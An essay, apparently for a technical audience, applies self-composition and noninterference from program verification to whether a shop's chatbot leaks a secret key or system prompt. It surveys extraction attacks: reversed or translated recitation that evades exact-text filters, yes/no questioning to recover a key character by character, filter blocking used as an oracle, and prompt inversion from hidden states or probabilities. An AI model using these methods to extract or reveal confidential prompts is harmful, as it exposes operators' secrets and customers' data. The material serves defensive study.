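# Self-composition as a test of whether a deployed AI model reveals its system prompt or training data

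## What would it mean for a language model's outputs to keep a secret?

Self-composition is a computer security technique for checking whether a program reveals secret data. An analyst joins the program to a second copy of itself, gives both copies the same public inputs but different secrets, and checks whether their visible outputs can differ. Security researchers developed it for ordinary software, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also reveal secrets. Companies deploy them with hidden instructions and train them on text that may include private records, and either can appear in an answer. Applying the technique to such a model requires an exact definition of keeping a secret, and the one security researchers use is stricter than most people would guess.

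### A chatbot as a program

For this purpose, a deployed language model is an ordinary program with a very large table of constants. Training sets these constants, called weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. The program's input is text called the context, which it reads as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). It uses the weights and the context to calculate a probability for every token that might come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats until the answer is complete.

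The user types only part of that context. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that an application assembles it from the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and sometimes adds retrieved documents and the outputs of software tools. The developer's instructions are the system prompt, which the operator places before the user's messages to direct the model and which the user usually can't see. Labels mark who each passage came from, but Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) stress in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these are only a convention and don't enforce any separation. The network receives one stream of tokens, and only its training inclines it to give the operator's text priority over the user's.

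A shop's support chatbot might have a system prompt that contains tone instructions (be brief, be friendly), a discount rule (offer 15 percent off to customers who threaten to cancel, and don't advertise this), and an access key, 16 random letters and digits that open the order database. OWASP, an organization that publishes security guidance, warns developers against putting such keys in system prompts because some do. Serpa and colleagues tested how well models keep a similar string secret. They placed a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models, ordered each model never to reveal it, and had an AI agent, steered by a human researcher, try to extract it, which worked on 296 of the models. The prompt didn't include the code's purpose, so the result doesn't establish that the same models would reveal a string labelled as a database key.

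On paper the whole chatbot is one function:

answer = F(W, s, q, r)

Here W stands for the weights, s for the system prompt, q for the user's messages and r for the random numbers used to pick the tokens. Together, these four arguments determine the answer. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of AI agents, uses similar notation, with the model's randomness as a separate argument.

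### Two kinds of secret

The system prompt is the argument s. The shop can rewrite it tonight, and every run tomorrow will use the new text.

A training record differs from a system prompt because it is not an argument of F. Suppose the developer's training text included a complaint letter with a customer's home address. The letter was an input to an earlier program, the training run, which turned the text into W. When someone later types a question, all that remains of the letter is whatever difference it made to the weights. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that encrypting source records does not establish the privacy of a model trained on their plaintext. The shop can see what the chatbot would have answered under another system prompt by running it again, but to see what it would have answered without the letter, somebody has to train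 another model.

In either case, the analyst divides the inputs into secret input, which the observer must not learn about, and public input, which the observer knows or chooses. The user's messages are public. How the analyst classifies each part of the system prompt depends on what the shop wants to protect. If the shop cares only about the access key, the key is the secret input, and the analyst treats the tone instructions and the discount rule as public, as though every customer had already read them.

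### Who is looking

The observer is the person or program trying to learn the secret, and an analyst defines the observer by what it can see and send. In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) argue that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. A program that is safe against someone who only reads its output may be unsafe against someone who also measures its running time or power consumption.

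The shop's observer is a customer who reads the text of the answers. Nayan and colleagues describe a realistic version of this observer as a remote client who can send any query at any time, mix probing questions with innocent ones, and adjust each new attempt based on earlier answers and refusals. The client has no access to the weights or the system prompt.

A customer can base each question on the answers so far. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong allow for this in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs* by modelling each user as a strategy, a function from everything seen so far to the next input. This is the most general approach, but Clark and Hunt (2008) proved in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that for programs without random choices, checking every fixed sequence of inputs is enough. Suppose that for any fixed list of questions, the answers are the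 same under two different keys. The first answer is the same, so a customer who bases the second question on it asks the same second question under both keys, gets the same second answer, and so on.

Random choices can break this argument. Clark and Hunt discuss a small program that shows a random bit x to the holder of the secret, reads back a bit y, and publishes 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only the published bit learns nothing about y. But because the holder sees x before choosing y, they can use the program to publish any message. A shop that writes its system prompt before the conversation starts can't do this by accident, but a tool that reads the model's random output and then feeds private data back into the context might.

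### Noninterference

The property that security researchers ask for dates from 1982. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, considered a computer with several groups of users and called one group noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does with its commands affects what the second group can see. Their formal version is a deletion test. Take any sequence of commands w, strike out every command that the first group issued, and call the result p(w). Then each user u in the second group must see the same output either way:

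output to u after w = output to u after p(w)

They assumed a deterministic machine and described it separately from the policy (who must not affect whom), so one has to prove that the machine satisfies the policy.

For programs with inputs and outputs it is handier to compare two runs. In the form that Sabelfeld and Myers give, a program is secure if any two starting states that agree on the public values lead to behaviour that the attacker can't tell apart. Split the shop's system prompt into tone instructions t, discount rule d and key k, and the requirement for the key reads:

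for all keys k and k′, all messages q and all random draws r: F(W, t, d, k, q, r) = F(W, t, d, k′, q, r)

Swap the key for any other key, and no customer, whatever they type, gets a different word back. (Giving both runs the same random draws is a simplification. A customer doesn't control the draws, and comparing random answers properly takes probabilities.)

The definition covers leaks in which the program never copies the secret anywhere. In an example from Sabelfeld and Myers, a program sets a public variable to 0, then changes it to 1 if a secret number is odd. No line of code copies the secret into the public variable, but the variable's final value reveals the secret's last binary digit. If the number is even, the program skips the second assignment, and the remaining 0 reveals that the number is even. For a chatbot, this means that a refusal or an empty reply counts as output like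 any other.

The definition is also demanding. If it applied to the entire system prompt, instructions about tone could not change the tone of the answers, so a workable policy has to state which facts about the prompt the answers may reveal. The shop wants them to reveal nothing about the key, but the network's design does not guarantee even that. *AgentSecBench* explains why in the case of outside text. The model takes in trusted and untrusted passages as one sequence, and its next-token calculation depends on both. That calculation can likewise depend on a key placed a few hundred tokens before the customer's question.

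### Why one transcript can't settle it

Suppose a customer asks for the key and the chatbot politely declines. Whether the secret stayed safe depends on what the chatbot would have said if the key had been different. If it would have declined in the same words, this pair of runs shows no leak. If a key beginning with a different letter would have produced a slightly different refusal, the reply leaked information about the key, and nobody could tell from the first transcript alone.

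Strictly, a transcript containing the key is only half of the evidence that a model reveals it, because a program that prints the same 16 characters regardless of the key reveals nothing, even if those characters happen to match. This hardly matters for a random key, since 16 characters drawn from 62 letters and digits give about 5 × 10²⁸ possible keys. Serpa and colleagues also hid the key from their attacking agent, so the agent couldn't have typed it in. Their 296 captures are about as good as evidence from single transcripts gets. The evidence is weaker for the 50 models that answered but didn't reveal the key, since a failed attack shows only that those attempts failed. The other 17 models couldn't be tested.

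*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that removing passages from a model's training data does not always stop the model from completing them word for word. A match between an answer and a private record is therefore weaker evidence that training on the record caused the answer.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of requirements like noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider call the record of one run a trace. Many software requirements are properties of single traces. For example, an inspector can judge each run by itself to check that a system never writes to the network after reading a file. But under noninterference, whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the same system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of sets of traces a hyperproperty. Mathematically,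 it is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of all the systems that the policy allows.

A limit on average response time across all runs is a hard hyperproperty to check, because no finite set of observations can prove a violation. However slow the runs seen so far, enough quick ones later could bring the average down. Noninterference in a deterministic program is much easier to check, because any violation shows up in a pair of finite runs with the same public inputs and different visible outputs, and nothing that happens later can undo it. This makes noninterference a 2-safety property, a term that Clarkson and Schneider credit to Terauchi and Aiken. Other hyperproperties can require more than two runs. If a system splits a secret into ten shares and each run may output one share, it can take ten runs to show that the system reveals all ten.

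The shop can refute noninterference with two conversations that use the same questions and random draws but different keys, if the replies differ by even one word. To prove noninterference, someone has to cover every pair of keys and every conversation a customer could have, which is far too many to try one at a time. Self-composition helps because it turns a question about two runs of a program into a question about one run of a larger program, and computer scientists already have methods for proving things about single runs.

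### What an exact-text filter checks

A simpler defence is to search each answer for the text of the prompt and block the answer if it appears. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested a version that returns an empty reply whenever an answer shares five consecutive words with the secret prompt. Against an attack that asks the model to recite its prompt, the filter cut the success rate to zero on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an open model called Vicuna. The filter isn't sufficient, though, because an attacker can tell the model to alter the text in a way that lets the attacker recover the original, and there are endless ways to do so. The larger models in the test were more vulnerable, while the filter stopped nearly every attack on the smallest.

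Later work found the same weakness. *PSM* (2025), which proposes a way to rewrite system prompts so that they leak less, found that a five-word filter was competitive on some models when attackers wanted exact copies, but much worse when they asked for translations or paraphrases. Filters that block training data have the same problem. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot blocked suggestions that overlapped a training example by roughly 150 characters, but *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) got memorized code past the block by prompting for a different naming convention.

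These failures occur because the filter only checks whether one answer contains certain text, which is a property of a single trace. Two toy chatbots show how this differs from noninterference. The first prints the key backwards on request, so it passes every search for the key while revealing all of it. The second replies to every message with the same 16 characters. If the shop happens to choose those characters as its key, the chatbot fails the search even though it reveals nothing. This false alarm does the shop little harm, but missing the first chatbot's leak exposes its database.

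Smarter filters catch more leaks, but not all of them. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining a word-overlap score with a second language model that judges how much of the protected meaning an answer gives away. That can catch a translation. But a customer can still extract the key by asking only yes-or-no questions, if the chatbot answers truthfully. Six questions are enough to identify one character out of 62 possibilities, so 96 are enough for all sixteen characters. No single answer contains anything that a filter could recognize as the key. Noninterference rules out even the first answer, because it would have been different under some other key.

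A filter can also create a leak. Suppose the shop installs the five-word version, and a customer asks the chatbot to repeat the phrase "customers who threaten to cancel". An empty reply confirms that the phrase is in the prompt. The customer can then drop the first word, guess the next one, and work through the discount rule a word at a time. This would succeed even if the network ignored its system prompt, because the filter reads the secret and the customer can see when it blocks a reply. The whole service, including the filter, therefore has to satisfy noninterference.

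## How does self-composition check that a program keeps a secret?

In self-composition, the analyst first copies the program P and renames every variable in the copy, so that x becomes x′ and y becomes y′. The copy, P′, performs the same calculation as P on its own variables. The analyst then joins the two into one program, P; P′, which runs P to the end and then runs P′. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004) named the technique in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*.

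P never uses the renamed variables, so P′ starts from their initial values. One run of the joined program therefore contains two independent runs of the original, and noninterference can be stated in terms of the joined program's final values.

Let x stand for the public variables and y for the secret ones. The analyst has to prove

{x = x′} P; P′ {x = x′}

This is a Hoare triple, named after Tony Hoare, who in 1969 published a logic for proving programs correct. It means that if the condition on the left (the precondition) holds when the program starts, and the program finishes, then the condition on the right (the postcondition) holds at the end. Here, if the copies start with equal public values and both finish, their final public values must also be equal. The precondition doesn't mention the secrets, y and y′, so they can have any values, and one proof covers every pair.

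For the shop's chatbot, y would be the access key. The public variables would hold the customer's messages, the tone instructions, the discount rule, the random draws and, at the end, the answer.

### Three short programs

For short programs, the easiest way to prove a triple is to work backwards from the postcondition. To find what must be true before an assignment x := e, the analyst takes the condition that must be true after it and replaces x with e.

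Take the program x := y; x := 0, which copies the secret into the public variable and then overwrites it with zero. Joined to its copy, it reads

x := y; x := 0; x′ := y′; x′ := 0

At the end, x must equal x′, so x must equal 0 before the last assignment, x′ := 0. The assignment x′ := y′ doesn't change x, so the requirement stays the same. Before x := 0, the requirement becomes 0 = 0, which is always true. The triple therefore holds, so the program is safe.

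Without the overwriting, the program is just x := y, and the joined program is x := y; x′ := y′. Working backwards from x = x′ gives x = y′ and then y = y′. The precondition doesn't guarantee that the two secrets are equal, so the proof fails, and choosing unequal secrets gives a counterexample. If both copies start with a public value of 0 and have the secrets 3 and 5, they finish with public values of 3 and 5.

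The method also catches leaks through a branch. Phan (2013), in *Self-composition by Symbolic Execution*, uses a password check, with h for the stored password, l for the user's attempt and o for the reply:

if h = l then o := true else o := false

The public input and the public output now have different names, so the triple is {l = l′} P; P′ {o = o′}. The replies match only if h = l and h′ = l′ are both true or both false. Suppose the user types 4711 in both runs, but the password is 4711 in one and 1234 in the other. One reply is true and the other is false, which proves a leak.

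The leak is small, but Phan notes that an attacker with enough attempts can learn the whole password. A four-digit code takes at most 10,000 attempts. Every working login violates noninterference in this way, so practical policies have to permit some leaks.

### Comparison with type systems

Type systems are a more common way to check for leaks. A simple one labels every variable public or secret and examines the program line by line. It rejects any line that assigns an expression containing a secret variable to a public variable. It also rejects any assignment to a public variable inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret, so it catches the password check.

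Such a system also rejects x := y; x := 0, because the first assignment breaks the rules and the checker ignores that the second erases the value. Phan gives two more harmless programs that typing rules reject. One calculates o := h − h + 3, and the other is a password check that returns false in both branches.

Type systems are fast, usually need no human help, and let an analyst check the parts of a program separately. But Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk point out in the 2011 journal version of their paper that each new programming language or secrecy policy needs a redesigned type system and a new soundness proof. Self-composition produces an ordinary program and an ordinary triple, so an analyst can use existing verification tools for the language.

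A simple type system would reject any chatbot, whatever its weights, because the network reads the key along with the rest of its input and every answer would be labeled secret. A method can approve such a network only if it examines what the calculation does with the key, as self-composition does.

### Soundness, completeness and undecidability

Every finishing run of P; P′ consists of two finishing runs of P, and any two finishing runs of P can be combined into one of P; P′. The triple is therefore true exactly when no two finishing runs of P violate noninterference. A sound verifier using self-composition therefore never accepts a leaking program, provided that the program always finishes.

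Every true triple also has a proof, provided the analyst can supply any true fact about numbers that the proof needs. Logicians call this relative completeness. Naumann (2020) explains in *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* that the rules of Hoare logic are complete in this sense for programs built from assignments, branches and loops. P; P′ is such a program, so the rules are also complete for pairs of runs.

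Knowing that a proof exists doesn't show how to find it, and for ordinary programs no algorithm can always decide whether the triple is true. Suppose a program Q never uses the secret, and the line x := y is added at its end. If Q finishes, the combined program publishes the secret, so the triple is false. If Q runs forever, the last line never executes, and the triple is true because no run finishes. A tool that always gave the right verdict could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Real verifiers sometimes run out of time or return no verdict.

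This barrier doesn't apply to a chatbot with fixed weights, a limited context and a cap on the length of its answers. Such a chatbot has finitely many possible runs, so a computer could in principle check them all, but in practice there are too many.

### What the construction assumes

Renaming must not change what the program does, and the copies must not affect each other. A 2019 reading note on the 2004 paper, also titled *Secure information flow by self composition*, warns that this can fail if the program is written in a language that isn't memory-safe. Such a program can write past the end of an array and overwrite a variable that belongs to the other copy. Shared storage causes a similar problem. If a chatbot saves notes from one conversation and reads them in the next, the analyst has to give each copy its own notes, or the second run will start with notes that the first has changed.

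The plain triple also works best for deterministic programs. A program that publishes the result of a coin toss fails it even if the program uses no secret, because the two copies can get different results unless they receive the same random draws.

Finally, the triple covers only runs that finish. Consider a program that loops forever if the secret is 0 and otherwise sets x to 1. The triple holds, because whenever both copies finish, both have set x to 1. But a user who waits long enough can reasonably conclude that the secret is 0. Darvas, Hähnle and Sands give a stronger formula in *A Theorem Proving Approach to Analysis of Secure Information Flow*. It excludes such programs by requiring that if a program finishes with one secret, it also finishes with every other secret and the same public input.

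Even the stronger formula misses some leaks. For example, a program might print 1, 2, 3 and so on, and freeze when it reaches the secret number. It never finishes, whatever the secret is, so it passes both tests, but anyone watching the screen can read the secret. To catch this leak, the analyst has to compare the output as it appears, as well as the values at the end. A cap on a chatbot's answer length avoids this problem, because every run finishes and the analyst can compare complete answers.

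### From a renamed copy to working tools

Naumann traces the idea of self-composition, which is older than the name, to a 1983 paper by Nissim Francez. Francez observed that a program followed by a copy of itself with renamed variables is still a program, so ordinary Hoare logic can prove facts about pairs of runs. Barthe and colleagues rediscovered the construction two decades later and applied it to secrecy.

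Shortly before them, Darvas and colleagues had expressed the same comparison in dynamic logic, which is related to Hoare logic but lets formulas contain programs. They presented a short version at a workshop in 2003. They used KeY, a general-purpose theorem prover for Java Card, the version of Java that runs on smart cards, without adapting it for security.

Their main formula used only one copy of the program. It holds if, for every public input, the program produces the same result whatever the secret is. KeY proved this for a program much like x := y; x := 0 in 12 steps, within a fraction of a second. For the direct leak, KeY stopped at the unprovable goal of showing that a single number equals every possible secret, and this goal showed where the leak was.

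The researchers also tried a formula with two copies and found that proofs could become much longer. A prover must consider every path through the first copy combined with every path through the second, so in the worst case the proof grows with the square of the original's size. One test program repeatedly subtracted 1 from a positive secret and copied the result to the public variable until the secret reached 0. The public variable always ends at 0, so the program is safe. KeY needed 164 steps with one copy and 497 with two. For the two-copy proof, a person also had to supply two different induction hypotheses, one for each loop.

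They then cut the two-copy proof to 300 steps by fixing the secret in one copy at a convenient reference value, in this case 1, and letting only the other vary. If every secret gives the same output as the reference secret, then any two secrets give the same output. For the shop's 16-character key, this reduces the number of comparisons per conversation from about 10⁵⁷ pairs of keys to about 5 × 10²⁸. The shortcut works only when the policy requires outputs to be exactly equal. If the policy allows small differences, two outputs can each differ from the reference output by the allowed amount and from each other by up to twice that amount.

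Terauchi and Aiken, who introduced the term 2-safety, tested self-composition with automatic verifiers in 2005. In a passage that Phan quotes, they report that existing tools could not verify many realistic programs efficiently, or at all, and that they had strong reasons not to expect future tools to do better. They attributed this to redundancy in the joined program, whose two halves are nearly identical. A verifier that treats the halves as unrelated code has to rediscover every connection between them. To address this, they used type information to transform the program before checking it.

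Phan's own method first explores a single copy of the program by symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols instead of numbers and records each possible path as a condition and a formula for the output. It then compares the paths using an automatic solver. One of Phan's examples outputs h + l if the secret h is below 16, and l otherwise. The secrets 1 and 2 follow the same path but give different outputs, so the program leaks directly. The secrets 1 and 17 follow different paths and also give different outputs, so the branch leaks too. A program with n paths needs n(n + 1)/2 such comparisons, and the method works only if the number of paths is finite.

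### Running the copies in step

An analyst can also alternate between the two copies, one step at a time, instead of finishing one before starting the other. Researchers call any such combination a product program. The order doesn't change whether the program is secure, but it can make the proof far easier.

Suppose a program calculates a checksum of a customer's message, one character at a time, and never uses the secret:

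c := 0; i := 0; while i < n do (c := 31 × c + q[i]; i := i + 1)

Here q[i] is the character at position i of the message, and n is the message's length. If the copies run one after the other, the prover reaches the end of the first copy with a checksum c and nothing to compare it with. To show later that c′ equals c, it needs an exact description of c as a function of the whole message, so in effect it has to work out and prove what the program calculates. Francez noticed this problem in 1983, according to *KestRel* (2024), a paper on building product programs automatically.

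If the copies run in lock-step, so that each completes one turn of the loop before either begins the next, the prover needs only the statement that i = i′ and c = c′, along with the fact that the messages are equal. This statement, called an inductive invariant, is true before the loop starts. If it is true before a turn, it is true afterwards, because both copies apply the same operation to the same numbers. At the end, it gives the required result. The same invariant would work equally well for a much more complicated checksum formula.

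*Alignment Completeness for Relational Hoare Logics* (2021) notes that the proof rules for lock-step reasoning can't prove every true statement by themselves, although they are enough in some practical cases. They run into difficulty when the secret affects how many times a loop runs, because the copies then no longer run the same steps together.

*Property Directed Self Composition* (Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a program that inserts a secret number into a public array. One loop counts upwards until it finds the right place for the number, so the count then would reveal where the number belongs. After the insertion, another loop keeps counting to the end of the array. The final count is the same for every secret, so the program is safe. When two copies run in lock-step, however, one can leave the first loop while the other is still searching. Their counts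 then differ, so the simple invariant that they are equal fails.

Their tool, PDSC, searches for an order of execution and an invariant at the same time. For the array program, it found an order in which the counts stay equal. A copy that finishes searching early does its insertion while the other waits. Both then resume counting together, even though one is in its second loop and the other is still in its first.

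The order does have to be fair, meaning it can't leave an unfinished copy waiting forever. If only the first copy ever ran, the joined program would never finish, and every triple about it would be true for that reason alone.

PDSC can't settle every case, because the problem is undecidable. It searches only for invariants that combine facts from a finite list, which it extracts from the program or receives from a user, and its running time can grow exponentially with the length of that list. If it finds no such invariant, the program may still be secure. PDSC succeeded on five programs that need an unusual order, taking between 2.8 and 58.2 seconds on each. SYNONYM, the leading tool at the time, failed on all five. On a set of Java programs from earlier research, lock-step was enough for all but one, on which PDSC ran out of time.

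The checksum is easy to check because it doesn't use the secret, so the copies agree at every step. When two copies of a chatbot's network read different keys, their internal numbers can differ from the first layer onwards. A proof then has to show that these differences disappear before they reach the answer, and running the copies in lock-step isn't enough to show that.

*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) extends Alloy, a language for describing system designs, to compare runs. The extension matches the runs at their public events and allows any number of secret events in between. *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) includes a noninterference proof for a program that frees one piece of memory and allocates another. Earlier logics for simple variables don't cover such programs.

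### What a successful proof certifies

A proof of the triple covers every pair of secrets with every public input, including combinations that no tester would think to try. For the shop, it would mean that no conversation could produce an answer that depends on the key.

The guarantee applies only to the program as modelled and to an observer who sees only what the model counts as output. Svenningsson and Sands (2009), in *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification*, give an example from cryptography. A standard routine for raising a number to a secret power, which serves as the key, goes through the key bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. Someone who measures the total running time can therefore estimate how many 1s the key contains, and if they can also choose the inputs and repeat the measurement, they can recover the key. A proof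 that compares only the final values would miss this leak.

Svenningsson and Sands add a variable that records which way the program goes at each branch, and they treat that record as public output. Self-composition then works as before, and the proof also covers an observer who can tell which instructions run. It doesn't cover an observer who measures how power consumption varies with the numbers being multiplied, because in their model, power consumption doesn't depend on those numbers.

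Likewise, a proof about the text of the shop's answers would not rule out a leak through response times. If the shop later retrains the model or installs a filter that reads the system prompt, the analyst needs a new proof for the changed program.

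## Can a system prompt stay secret if it is meant to shape the answers?

If the analyst treats the shop's entire system prompt as the secret, the two-copy triple is false, and the chatbot fails the test even if it never repeats a word of the prompt. Noninterference requires the chatbot to give the same answers under every system prompt. A shop writes a system prompt to change the answers customers get, so a chatbot that follows it violates noninterference.

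The discount rule is a counterexample. Suppose one copy of the chatbot has the shop's rule and the other has a rule that forbids discounts, and a customer tells each copy that they are about to cancel. The first copy offers 15 percent off, while the second only apologizes. The public inputs match but the answers differ, so the customer learns something about the prompt even though neither copy quotes it.

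A system prompt that sets a tone, a role or a sales policy has to change the model's answers to work. A prompt could be useful without changing the answers customers see, for example if it only instructed the model to forward complaints to a manager. Researchers who use language models as simulated survey respondents rely on prompts to change the answers. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for such surveys, treats one model with two different system prompts as two different models, because the prompts lead to different probability distributions over answers.

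A failed triple doesn't show how much an observer can learn. The discount offer reveals that the shop gives discounts, but not the wording of the rule, let alone the key. How much of the prompt the observer can reconstruct depends on whether they see the network's internal numbers, its probabilities or only its text.

### What the internal numbers preserve

As a network processes a context, each layer calculates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The final layer's state at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, two different prompts have zero probability of ending in the same state, even though many of the network's components discard information when considered alone.

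The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length. It shows that, with probability one, any two different contexts produce different final states at the last token, which makes the mapping from contexts to states injective. The model's components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU satisfy. The theorem also requires that the starting weights be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and that training use a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

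To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. They construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final state, and the proof shows that this remains true after training. Since there are only finitely many possible prompts, the result extends from one pair to all pairs.

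The proof treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a hidden state has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying a prompt that fills the 1,024-token context takes about 16,000 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state.

Such collisions are hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found none. Rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits didn't create any either. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) examines the effect of rounding the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. It reports no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits, and a modest number at 4 bits.

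Injectivity also makes an attack possible. The hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Someone who has the weights and the states at every position in one layer can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then do the same for the second token, and so on. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovered all 100 of its 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. About a tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't need the text to make sense, and a random access key would offer no extra protection. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied a different search method on GPT-2's last layer and concluded that its hidden states are as sensitive as the original text.

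The shop's customers don't see hidden states. An outside company that runs some of the network's layers might see them, as might someone who obtains a leaked cache. Even then, SIPIT needs the state at every position. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues don't give an efficient way to recover the prompt from it, which they leave to future work.

### Reconstruction from probabilities

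Some services give customers next-token probabilities, which contain nearly as much information as the model's last hidden state. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that the probabilities determine this state up to a linear transformation, provided the transformation loses no information. They could easily meet this condition in practice.

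For *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages and measured how the next-token probabilities changed later in the passage. A measure of change dominated by the most likely tokens could fall to zero as the distance from the swapped word grew. But the exact probabilities still differed, and much of the remaining information about the swapped word was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

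Morris and colleagues then trained a second network to reconstruct a prompt from a single list of probabilities, using 2.33 million prompts. It recovered 27 percent of test prompts exactly from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 23 percent from the chat version. Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities from many steps of the answer and raised the figure for the chat version to 51 percent.

Nazir and colleagues' method scored 89 out of 100 for overlap between the tokens of the real and reconstructed prompts on ordinary prompts similar to its training data, but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised those two scores to 51 and 44. Nazir and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because chat training discourages models from revealing their system prompts.

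### Reconstruction from ordinary answers

A customer who sees only text has less information, but can still recover much of a system prompt. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* by asking Llama 2's chat version eight questions under each of 500 system prompts. From the eight answers, their method reconstructed only two of the 500 prompts exactly, but GPT-4o, which they used in place of human judges, gave the reconstructions an average score of 94.2 out of 100. The best earlier method scored 79.2 and got none exactly right.

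The test favoured the attacker in two ways. GPT-3.5 had written all the system prompts, including the 15,000 used for training, so the test prompts probably resembled the training prompts. The attacker also needed access to the model's weights, which is realistic only if the shop uses a model with public weights.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PTP* a method that reconstructs a prompt from a single answer, without access to the model's weights. They trained a network on text with its tokens in reverse order, so that it could start from the end of an answer and continue back into the prompt. It recovered about 65 percent of 100 short user prompts exactly from a small Qwen3 model, but only 17 percent from Llama 2. They didn't test it on system prompts.

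Two prompts can also produce the same text even though their hidden states differ. Ye and colleagues point out that "3-1" and "1+1" can both produce the answer "2". No method can determine from that answer alone which prompt produced it.

When these methods work from text, they mainly recover what the answers display. A role, a tone or a field of knowledge affects almost every reply, so eight replies are enough to infer it. A random key that the model ignores leaves almost no evidence in ordinary answers. The shop therefore needs a policy that accepts leaks of the role, tone or field but forbids leaks of the key.

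### Changing the precondition

Security researchers handle necessary leaks with declassification, a stated exception to noninterference that specifies which facts about a secret a program may release. In a two-copy proof, only the precondition changes. Let g be the release function, which takes the secret y and returns the facts that the program may reveal. The triple becomes

{x = x′ and g(y) = g(y′)} P; P′ {x = x′}

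The two secrets must now agree on the released facts and may differ in every other way. If two secrets disagree on a released fact, the triple does not constrain that pair, so different outputs no longer count as a leak.

If the policy for the earlier password check releases only whether the attempt was correct, the precondition requires that the two users type the same attempt and that it is either right in both runs or wrong in both. The replies must then match, so the program passes. A version that also printed the password's first digit would still fail, because the same wrong attempt could be checked against passwords that start with different digits.

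Sabelfeld and Myers called a policy of this kind delimited release. The programmer marks the expressions whose values the program may reveal, and the definition compares any two starting states that agree on those values and on the public inputs. The expressions refer to the secrets as they were at the start, which matters if the program changes them. Suppose a program may release the average of three salaries, but first overwrites all three with Alice's salary and then publishes the "average". The code releases only the expression that the policy permits, yet it reveals what Alice earns. Delimited release rejects this program because starting salaries with the same average can produce different outputs. If Alice's salary comes first, the program publishes 30 when the salaries are 30, 40 and 50, but 50 when they are 50, 40 and 30.

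Barthe and colleagues' account of self-composition already has room for such policies. It uses two relations, one for the pairs of starting states that the analyst wants to compare and one for the pairs of final states that the observer can't tell apart. Written as a triple, the general requirement is

{I} P; P′ {J}

Equality of the public variables is the simplest choice for both I and J. For delimited release, the analyst adds the condition on g to I and leaves J unchanged. If the logic can express both relations, the analyst can use the same proof rules and verification tools as before.

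For the shop, the secret is the system prompt s, made up of tone instructions t, discount rule d and key k. If the shop accepts that customers may learn everything except the key, the release function is g(s) = (t, d), and the triple is

{t = t′, d = d′, q = q′, r = r′} P; P′ {a = a′}

where q stands for the customer's messages, r for the random draws and a for the answer. Both copies are equally friendly and offer the same discounts, so the earlier counterexample disappears. If one copy has a key starting with A and the other a key starting with B, the answers still have to match word for word. A chatbot that reveals one character of the key fails, but one that recites the entire discount rule passes, because the policy has released it.

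### Who writes the release function?

The policy for the key is easy to write because the key occupies a known place in the prompt, but the policy for the discount rule is harder. The shop wants customers to get the discount without learning the rule, so the policy should release only the discount due in a particular conversation, written offer(d, q). The precondition would then require offer(d, q) = offer(d′, q) instead of d = d′.

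Suppose one rule gives a 15 percent discount to customers who threaten to cancel, while the other gives it to everyone. A customer who threatens to cancel gets the same discount under both rules, so the triple requires the same answer, and the customer can't tell which rule is in force. If a customer only asks about opening hours, the rules give different discounts, so the triple doesn't restrict the answers.

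To use this policy, someone has to define "offer" exactly, including whether a message like "I've been looking at another shop" counts as a threat to cancel. A list of keywords is precise but misses paraphrases. A second language model could classify the messages, and since it is a program, it would technically give an exact definition. But the proof would then have to cover both networks, and the classifier's mistakes would become part of the policy.

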